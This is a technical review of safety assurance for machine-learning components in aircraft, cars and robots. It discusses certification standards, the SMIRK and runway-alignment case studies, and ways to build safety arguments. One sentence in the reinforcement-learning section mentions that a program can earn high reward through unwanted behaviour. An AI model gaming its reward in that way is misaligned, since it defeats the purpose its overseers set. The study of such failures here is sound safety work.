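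Lists have practical advantages, though. An assessor can more easily check whether a company has run a required test than whether its argument is sound, and can compare two companies' results on the same test. CARIAD's complaint about ISO/PAS 8800 is essentially a request for a more definite list. A free-form argument can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

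The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that a safety case must address or show to be irrelevant, while ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes activities and documents but does not set pass marks. A list works well for deciding what to test. Any camera used outdoors should be tested in fog, in low sun and with a dirty lens, and a written list would have helped the team that left fog out of its railway labels.

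The right pass mark for a detector depends on the rest of the vehicle, so robustness evidence about the detector alone is a poor basis for setting it. In the stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues, changing how hard the car braked changed how often it ran the altered sign, even with the same detector, so no single detector score could have been the right limit for both braking strengths.

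## Adapting aviation certification

Like the car and industrial standards, aviation's rules prescribe a development process for software and assign no failure probability to the finished program. Engineers show that an aircraft meets its probability limits from hardware failure rates alone. A neural network fits this approach badly because it is software with a measurable error rate.

### How airborne software gets approved

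Work starts with a functional hazard assessment, for which the industry guideline ARP4761 describes the method. Engineers take each function, such as steering on the runway, and ask what would happen in each phase of flight if it stopped working or went wrong without anyone noticing. The severity of the effect sets both a probability limit and a design assurance level (DAL). For large airliners the scale is:

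| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| None | No limit | E |

A companion guideline, ARP4754A, describes how engineers pass these levels down from aircraft functions to systems and their parts. DO-178C lists the objectives that software must meet at each level, and DO-254 does the same for complex electronics.

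Under DO-178C, developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from directly. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests ran. If some lines never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

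Level D requires no structural coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose some code deploys the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test with both conditions true is enough for level C. Level A needs two more, each with a different condition false. At the upper levels, someone other than the developer must also check many of the objectives.

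### The objectives a network cannot meet

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues examine 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, since its weights determine what the code does. Four objectives then cannot be met as written.

| Objective | Purpose | Problem with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Identify low-level requirements that no higher requirement implies, and report them to the safety engineers | Exposes behaviour that the designers added | Nobody can tell which weights produce such behaviour |
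| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Shows that every part of the design has a purpose | No weight corresponds to "recognise signs within 75 metres" |
| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | Shows that no part of the design is untested | No accepted measure exists of what it means to cover the weights |
| Cover every statement of the code | Finds untested or unrequested code | One image runs nearly all of it |

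A neural network would get a nearly perfect score on the last objective, code coverage, but the score would be worthless. Coverage is supposed to expose unrequested behaviour, which in a network is in the weights, and the same few loops of code process all of them. For cars, Salay and Czarnecki mention neuron coverage as a substitute, but nobody has established how much of it each assurance level should require.

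*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. However, all four problem objectives apply only at level C and above, so networks could still be used in minor roles.

### The sign classifier at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used that leeway for a classifier that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera during taxiing. As in Schumann's account, the network needs only level D if it reads signs out to the pilot, but level B or A if it guides the aircraft autonomously. It needs level C if it warns the pilot and brakes when the pilot doesn't react.

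For the level D version, the team counted the training images, together with the written requirements, as the high-level software requirements. Reviewers can then check the images much as they would check text, for accuracy, consistency and a link to a written requirement. The team addressed eight of the eleven level D development and verification objectives this way. It set aside the other three, which concern software architecture and the target computer, because machine learning hardly changes them.

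The team used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30 percent of them for testing, and 50 real images taken mostly from online cockpit videos. The network scored above 99 percent on the combined test set, where the requirement was 95 percent. The team calls this score precision but defines it as the share of actual signs found, which is recall, so false detections don't lower it. The 95 percent requirement is arbitrary, as the team acknowledges, whereas Pai later derived his limit from a hazard.

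DO-178C has a robustness objective even at level D. It means much the same as in ISO 26262, that the software must cope with abnormal inputs. The team tested this with signs in poor light or visibility and with objects that carry text but are not signs. The network passed on a sign in poor visibility if it either found the sign or reported nothing, and it passed on the other objects if it reported nothing. A network that never reported anything would have scored 100 percent, so passing this test is no evidence that the network can find a sign in fog. The rule is still consistent with the requirements, under which the system only has to work in clear visibility, and reporting nothing does little harm while pilots read the signs themselves.

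When the network failed tests, the team looked for the causes, added training images for the weak conditions and retested until the score was high enough. Once a team has chosen training data by looking at test failures, the test score no longer gives a fair estimate of the model's error rate on new images. Fixing failures and retesting is good practice for ordinary software because a corrected fault normally stays corrected.

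### Two networks and a monitor for level C

For the version that can brake, Dmitriev and colleagues added a second network and a monitor. The first network, YOLOv2, runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the simulator FlightGear. The second, Faster R-CNN, runs in Python and was trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements call for different hardware. The monitor forwards the first network's output only if both networks detect the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

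This design makes level C possible because aviation practice allows two independent parts to have a lower level than the function they jointly protect. Each network needs only level D, where the four impossible objectives don't apply. Of the 23 objectives, the team met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code on its target computer. The paper attributes the remaining five to the architecture, but its table does so for only four. The table leaves the fifth, which concerns how parts of the code affect each other, to conventional analysis outside the study.

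The team also found that tracing requirements to data can partly substitute for tracing them to weights. It tagged images with the conditions they show and used a tool to chart how many images covered each data requirement. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, three distances, three camera heights and three sideways offsets, which makes 1,296 combinations. The first network's dataset had only 500 images, so most combinations had no images, even if every individual value was covered.

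The listed distances run from 10 to 16 metres, although the system is supposed to recognise signs within 75 metres. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A system that first recognised the sign at 16 metres would brake too late. A reviewer who checked only that the images matched the data requirements would not notice this problem.

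The case for level C depends on the two networks rarely making the same dangerous mistake, but the team did not measure how often they do. It measured how much the networks' boxes overlap on test images, as the shared area divided by the combined area. The mean was 0.66. The team set the monitor's threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, without calculating the remaining hazard. Using different languages and programmers protects against shared bugs, but snow covering a sign could make both networks miss it. Their answers would then agree, and the monitor would not flag the error.

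Requiring agreement also raises the number of missed signs, as with any pair of channels. If each network independently misses 1 sign in 100, about 1 sign in 50 produces no usable detection. In nearly all of these cases the output is marked invalid, so the aircraft can detect that something is wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the crew or the braking system responds to an invalid signal.

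The topics that Dmitriev and colleagues leave to future work include robustness analysis and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They therefore present their level C argument as complete without any measurement of how the networks behave under disturbance.

### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is instead writing objectives for trained models. According to a comparison by Dmitriev and colleagues, its 2023 guidance has no counterpart to any of the four objectives that networks cannot meet. The agency proposes *learning assurance*, a process that focuses assurance on the data and the training. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

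The process adds a second V to the V-model, forming a W. Going down the first V, a team writes requirements, collects and checks data, and trains the model. In the middle of the W, before any flight hardware exists, the team verifies the trained model, so faults in the data or training show up before implementation. Going down the second V, the team implements the model on the target computer. Going back up, it verifies the implemented version and integrates it.

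In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an applicant should be able to show that the data are representative and that the model performs adequately, generalises and is robust. Pai's sample-size calculation is one way to support a claim of generalisation. Robustness testing is part of the assurance evidence, which needs a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. Authorities should also ask whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

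This requires the link that robustness benchmarks lack, but the paper gives no method for making it and no target scores. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for assessing generalisation, data and robustness. The agency wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

EASA published Issue 02 of its guidance in March 2024. It covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which can act under human oversight. These levels describe the human role and are separate from assurance levels A to E. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 AI, in which people have little or no real-time role.

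Formal rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

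Regulators set aims, but applicants usually show compliance through an industry standard such as DO-178C. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also limits the standard to level C and below, so developers cannot use the standard for a model if the hazard assessment requires a higher level.

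The draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a *machine learning constituent*, which the team assures as a single unit. Conventional standards apply to the rest of the system. System-level requirements govern the constituent's performance, data quality and development process, and the rigour increases with the severity of a failure.

The draft keeps aviation's existing view of failure probabilities. Sensors and processors can fail at random, but a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Yet the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A detector that must find 95 percent of signs and finds 96 percent would then be correct software, even though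 it misses 1 sign in 25. A fault tree that contains only hardware failures would omit those misses. Engineers would have to set the threshold from an analysis like Pai's or show that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate the misses.

Robustness would become part of being correct only if the threshold had to hold separately in rain, glare and darkness.

In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and as of December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so early users may have the text for six months without official examples of how to apply it.

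### An argument from three properties

For a level A system, neither of these routes is available yet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering a looser framework, the *Overarching Properties*, as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. It replaces the long list of objectives with three properties:

- *Intent*: the defined behaviour of the product is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
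- *Correctness*: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity has the same role as structural coverage, since both address unrequested behaviour, but developers may argue for innocuity in any way they can.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Such a system might land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated. The FAA-sponsored team, from General Electric companies, assumes level A whether or not a human can override the autopilot.

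The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, with an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. The network uses each accepted image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering corrections to the autopilot.

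Paul and colleagues used an existing public network. Its makers had simulated a Cessna Caravan on one runway, with a camera on the right wing, and shrunk each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that a verification tool could analyse the network. This makes the network small enough for the kind of proof that researchers have tried on ACAS Xu, although a proof about single images would again not show where the aircraft ends up. The table gives the squared error of five versions (lower is better).

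| Training images | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions greatly reduces the error at night, to below that of the version trained only on night images. The night error is still four to six times the error in the other conditions. The score combines errors in distance and angle, so it can't be converted into metres from the centreline. If it is a plain sum in square metres and square degrees, a score of 15.7 could mean a typical sideways error of 4 metres with perfect headings or a typical heading error of 4 degrees with perfect positions, which are different hazards.

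### How robustness enters the argument

Paul and colleagues connect the network's weaknesses to the aircraft in steps:

1. The hazard assessment identifies two catastrophic failures of the whole system, the loss of steering and incorrect steering.
2. One level down, these correspond to missing or dangerously misleading estimates from the three perception subsystems combined.
3. At the level of the network, the team adds a *robustness failure*, in which noise, tilt or a similar disturbance absent from the training data leads to a wrong estimate. It also adds an *out-of-distribution* failure, in which something like a recalibrated sensor changes the images, the filter rejects them and the network produces nothing.
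4. To counter the robustness failure, the team writes a requirement that the training data include all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions.
5. For wrong estimates that still get through, it writes a requirement on the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

This improves on a standalone robustness score because it links each disturbance to a named hazard. It also shows that making an input filter more cautious does not necessarily make the system safer. Rejecting doubtful images leads to fewer misleading estimates but more missing ones, and the study rates both as catastrophic.

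The three arguments rest on *premises*, statements that engineers must support with evidence. For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the development data must suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. For Correctness, the training, the model and its final implementation must satisfy the requirements, and measured robustness and accuracy are part of the evidence. The team also requires the data for final qualification to stay separate from the development data, which would have prevented the repeated use of test images in the level D sign classifier. For Innocuity, engineers must identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and counter each with a requirement on the component or on whatever receives its output.

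Paul and colleagues reason that if every failure condition is identified and countered, no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm. The argument is valid, but its weak point is the need to identify every condition. They concede in a footnote that proving the list complete is hard for systems in real environments, and their own list is only illustrative.

The example requirements also don't fully cover the hazards they address. A network could meet the one on training data by training on every known disturbance, yet still get many of them wrong. Paul and colleagues leave the quality of that requirement out of scope. None of the listed requirements limits the size of an error, and those on the perception function mention the angle to the runway but not the distance from the centreline.

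The ten-cycle rule catches disagreement, so it does not help if two or three networks make the same mistake. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and no requirement makes the networks differ from one another, as they did in the level C sign classifier. Ten cycles may also be too long. The study gives no cycle rate, but at ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would travel about 31 metres before the announcement. The version without a human has nobody to hear the announcement, and no requirement covers what the autopilot should do next.

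### What the runway study left undemonstrated

The study provides the structure of an argument but not the evidence to complete it. Paul and colleagues report no tests of the three-camera system and no simulated landings. The public model was trained only on images from the right wing, so the networks for the other two cameras are hypothetical. Paul and colleagues assumed Level A, which made the exercise demanding, and their report does not represent FAA policy.

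The model's test set had 26,396 images. If every estimate had been acceptable and every image independent, the 3/p rule would have supported an error rate below about 1 in 8,800 images. To get from that error rate to a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, engineers would need a great deal of evidence about the filter, the voting and the time available to recover. Paul and colleagues' open questions include how to quantify a model's failure probability, define abnormal inputs for the filter, test whether data are representative, and detect model failures during operation.

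### What each route buys

A company can propose the sign classifier's route today, which is a great advantage. Assessors already know the objectives and how to judge redundant designs. That may well be enough for a level D aid, where pilots still do the main task themselves. At level C the familiar format becomes risky, because the assessor has to accept independence between two networks in place of four missing objectives. The rules for lowering assurance levels come from conventional designs, and using separate programmers and languages protects less when the most likely shared cause of failure is an unusual scene.

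Learning assurance deals with the model more directly. Applicants must show that their data are representative and that the model generalises and is robust, so a team could not finish the process with robustness analysis still to do. It also gives applicants a common set of questions to answer. The drawbacks are that the process is new, its methods are still immature, and the joint standard goes no higher than level C. That limit seems sensible because nobody has much service experience with the process, and such experience is a large part of why people trust DO-178C.

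The Overarching Properties have no such ceiling, and engineers can use whatever evidence fits the system, including closed-loop tests and measurements of shared failures. But Paul and colleagues don't prescribe a method for showing that a premise holds. One assessor might accept a list of augmented training images as evidence of robustness, while another might require error limits for each lighting condition and thousands of simulated landings. Paul and colleagues expect each project to agree on a detailed plan suited to its assurance level, much as projects under DO-178C do. For a level A network, that plan would have to define how large an error is dangerous and how rare such errors must be, because the published argument specifies neither.

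Paul and colleagues would combine the routes, using the Overarching Properties only for the component with the neural network and existing standards for the flight management system and autopilot. This keeps the unfamiliar part of the argument small, but the argument for the network then depends on the flight management system catching the network's remaining errors. The engineers who certify that system therefore need to know how often those errors occur and whether the three networks make them at the same time.

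## Building the safety argument from the evidence

The Overarching Properties and UL 4600 both require developers to argue that a system is safe, but let them decide how to structure the argument. Engineers at the University of York developed a more detailed scheme for learned components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out six stages of work and a reusable argument for each. Each argument is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence such as a test report.

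### The six stages of AMLAS

1. **Scoping.** The team works out which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, given the rest of the design.
2. **Requirements.** It turns these into measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness. Experts or simulations then check that a model within the limits would keep the system safe.
3. **Data.** It defines what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
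4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, test them on the internal set and record the reason for each design choice.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on data that played no part in its development, and prove properties of it where they can.
6. **Deployment.** The team repeats the tests on the target hardware, tests the integrated system and plans how to monitor it in use.

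A robustness result belongs to the fifth stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same stop-sign detector as Hawkins's example for BSI. The detector must keep an average precision of 0.90 in fog. A test in artificial fog supports the claim that it meets this requirement, but only if the artificial fog resembles real fog and the test computer behaves like the one in the car. The result matters for safety only if 0.90 was the right limit, which is a claim from the second stage. The result may also stop applying at the sixth stage, because the car's computer may need a compressed network with less precise weights. The team would then need to repeat the test, since the original result is for a different model.

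Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Such data are good for finding faults, but they do not follow the operational profile, so a team that needs a failure probability for its fault tree has to reweight the results or collect a second dataset.

AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it in isolation from system-level standards. A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer shows why. Paterson and colleagues report that its clinical use revealed a hazard the designers had not identified. The tool can correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, and a test of detection alone would count this as a success.

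### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can check

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from start to finish in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and published the whole safety case, along with the code and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

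When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, an autoencoder, then compresses and rebuilds the part of the image that shows the object. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, the object is unlike the training data and SMIRK rejects it. Simple rules also exclude impossible results, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

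The hazard analysis found two dangers: failing to detect a pedestrian, and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). The table gives the safety argument for the first danger, from the hazard down to a test result. Each line is supposed to support the one above it.

| Level | Claim | Why it might not support the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not hit a pedestrian through a failure to brake | – |
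| System | SMIRK brakes whenever a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Braking may begin too late |
| Component | It recognises every pedestrian whom the radar reports as under 4 seconds away | The radar may not report the person |
| Model | It misses pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m | The misses may all show the same person |
| Test | It missed them in 3.2% of the verification images | The images may not resemble those in use |

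The safety argument is weakest in the step from the component to the model, where a requirement to detect every pedestrian becomes a requirement to detect pedestrians in 93 percent of images. Borg and colleagues adapted their limits from earlier research and checked them in simulation, but did not derive them from a tolerable rate of collisions.

The developers trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight human figures, and an independent team tested it on three others: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

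| Measure | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With the filter for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, the detector produces too many false detections. The filter solves that problem but makes misses within 50 metres about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

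SMIRK's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the test used a limit of 3 percent. The measured rate was 2.3 percent, so SMIRK passed the test but failed the requirement.

The other problem is that the filter mostly affected detection of one figure. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the road worker, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. Since the three figures appear about equally often, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8 percent of the images that show him within 50 metres, which is over the limit. Yet the robustness requirements include recognising pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the results for the child separately against the limits, because the detector had scored lower on children, but they did not do the same for the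 road worker.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the filter has rejected it, so one wrong rejection before braking starts could stop the car from braking for a person at all. This makes results correlated between images, which was also a problem in Pai's derivation. The miss rate per image is therefore weak evidence of the share of people SMIRK would fail to brake for.

### What the simulated drives add

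For the closed-loop tests, Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios with a pedestrian from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. Another 13 scenarios had a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid in place of the pedestrian. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs had been a random sample of real use, they would only show, at 95 percent confidence, that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 percent of encounters with pedestrians.

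In two of the 25 original scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, but both runs counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had slowed only to 15.99 m/s at impact. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance should have cut the impact speed to about 6 m/s, so the brakes must have taken effect much later. The paper doesn't explain the delay.

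A simulator also makes ghost braking look easy to avoid. Nothing appears on the road unless somebody scripts it, and the scenery hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. The filter learned to tell people from geometric shapes, so its perfect record doesn't show how it would handle deer, bins or advertising figures. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open how to specify examples of non-pedestrians for simulated data.

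The filter was hard to build even in this simple world. When it processed the whole image, it detected nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a cone and a person. Cropping the image to the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better. The filter was still unreliable at distances under 10 metres, so the team switched it off in that range.

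### Burton's causal model

AMLAS organises evidence by when a team produces it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, organises it by how a failure comes about. A shortcoming in development, such as too few images of road workers, leaves a weakness in the model. Certain inputs trigger the weakness and cause a wrong output, which becomes dangerous if nothing downstream corrects it. Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence:

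- direct measurements of how often the learned component fails
- tests of particular weaknesses in the model, including its robustness and whether its errors cluster
- the share of errors that monitors and other measures catch during operation
- design measures that prevent weaknesses, such as better training data

With enough representative tests, teams could measure the failure rate directly. They can rarely run that many, so they infer the rate partly from the other categories of evidence. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that they should make as small as possible. If they rely on a robustness score, they must therefore show that it correlates with the dangerous failures that remain. Stop-sign experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that this is hard to show, since the detector with the highest miss rate caused no violations.

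In Burton's own example, the table of countermeasures for pedestrians missed because of small image changes lists adversarial training, measured by robustness to disturbances, and robustness certificates, measured by the size of disturbance they cover. An engineer can't convert either measure into missed pedestrians per hour, but Burton wants researchers who propose such methods to show that the methods reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures.

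### Adding the numbers up

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, try to turn part of this leap into arithmetic. Let m be the rate at which a model misses stop signs in the conditions it was designed for, and o the share of use outside those conditions, where they assume that it always fails. Monitors catch a share d of the misses and a share g of the out-of-scope use. In slightly simplified form, the probability of an uncaught failure is at most

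m(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − g).

The miss rate m could come from ordinary testing or from an estimate like Dong and colleagues' pmi. In the example, the total may not exceed 0.002. The table shows how much of that is left for m as Kläs and colleagues add considerations one by one.

| Consideration | Highest miss rate the test may allow |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.0015 |
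| A monitor catches 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check catches about half of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

The last line is for the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. Under the same assumption, a target of one failure in a million would require fewer than one wrong label in a million, which seems unachievable with hand labeling. Label errors are also easy to overlook because a test score doesn't reveal them.

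Sampling error tightens the requirement further. To show with 99.99 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.002, a team with 100,000 test images must find fewer than 149 misses, although a rate of 0.002 would produce 200 on average. With label errors included and no monitors, it must find fewer than 64. Like Pai's sample sizes, these figures treat the images as independent. The confidence level also covers only sampling error, not uncertainty in the out-of-scope share, which depends largely on expert judgement.

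Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can measure what share of all such inputs a detector catches. They still recommend using one as a last line of defence. By this standard, the calculation should include the extra misses that SMIRK's filter causes but give the filter no credit for the unfamiliar inputs it catches.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

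Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to help people check whether an argument has left something out, which they cannot tell from numbers alone. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from *undercutting* ones, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. SMIRK's miss rate for the road worker rebuts the claim that it recognises people whatever their appearance. The lack of variety in the simulated objects undercuts the claim about ghost braking, though that claim might still be true.

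Assurance 2.0 also restricts how an argument can move from one claim to the next. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list five permitted steps: making a claim more concrete, substituting an equivalent claim, splitting it into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. *Side claims* justify each step. For SMIRK, replacing "every pedestrian" with "93 percent of images" would need a side claim that the two are equivalent for safety, and writing that claim down would probably have exposed the problem.

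The team must resolve each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. One proposed measure of confidence is the fraction of identified defeaters that have been resolved, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If nine out of ten are resolved, the tenth could still be minor or serious enough to invalidate the case. A team could also raise the fraction by listing and resolving trivial doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, reports their view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

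Assurance 2.0 also has no standard way to check that the search for defeaters was complete. Chen and colleagues propose a grid for self-driving cars. They divide a car's life into requirements, testing and the period after release, and look in each for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. A grid like this makes engineers look in more places, but it can't reveal the problems they missed there.

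### Whether a tidy argument hides weak evidence

A safety argument diagram looks complete when every claim has a box below it, even if the evidence in the box is poor. Chen and colleagues object that Goal Structuring Notation deals with how to present an argument and offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. They add that some teams draw the diagram after making all the decisions, so it only records them. The standard warning is the Nimrod safety case, whose writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

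Defenders of the diagram can reply that the weak evidence would exist without it and would be harder to find. SMIRK partly supports this reply. Because Borg and colleagues wrote down each requirement next to its test and published results for each figure, an outsider can find the wrong limit and the road worker's miss rate with simple arithmetic. But someone has to do that arithmetic, and far fewer people can when a company keeps its safety case confidential.

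SMIRK also gives a little evidence about whether reviewers catch such flaws. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, one of the requirements and one of the data specification. Reviewers read each document individually before comparing findings, and the team used the individual results to estimate how much work remained. The inspections found gaps and led to two of the robustness requirements, including the one on appearance that the road worker's results later contradicted. However, they took place before the final tests, so the inspectors could not have noticed the mismatch between the 1 percent and 3 percent limits. The paper's scientific reviewers could have noticed it, but it remains in the paper.

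One safety case is not enough to estimate how often reviewers detect flaws, particularly as nobody knows how many flaws it contains. Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. Until someone has done that with safety cases for learned components, a reviewer's approval is hard to weigh as evidence.

### When the model learns by trial and error

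AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. There is no fixed set of labelled data, and a single action is rarely right or wrong by itself. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. In the data stage, the team now writes plans for training, internal testing and verification. Its safety requirements apply to whole sequences of actions. The team also has to test more than the reward, because a program can earn a high reward through unwanted behaviour.

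The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions, then 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before running out of energy | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
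| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets all three requirements in general but fails two of them near the obstacle, and they recommend that the team return to an earlier stage. Their recommendation is sound, but the results for random starts are weaker than they look. With 500 trials, a score of 60.8 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 percent. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, and many missions could exceed the limit of 20 steps even though the average is 15.5.

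The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and used a program to check it against the requirements. The paper's formulas for two requirements swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so as written they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only with the codes corrected. It still shows why AMLAS requires a separate justification that a formal property expresses what the safety requirement meant.

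### Systems without a full specification

Unlike delivery vehicles, which have a defined task, general-purpose AI systems such as large language models accept almost any request, and developers discover some of their abilities only after training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions of traditional safety cases that no longer hold for these systems: that engineers know what the system can do, that they can tell a right output from a wrong one, and that the system stays the same after approval.

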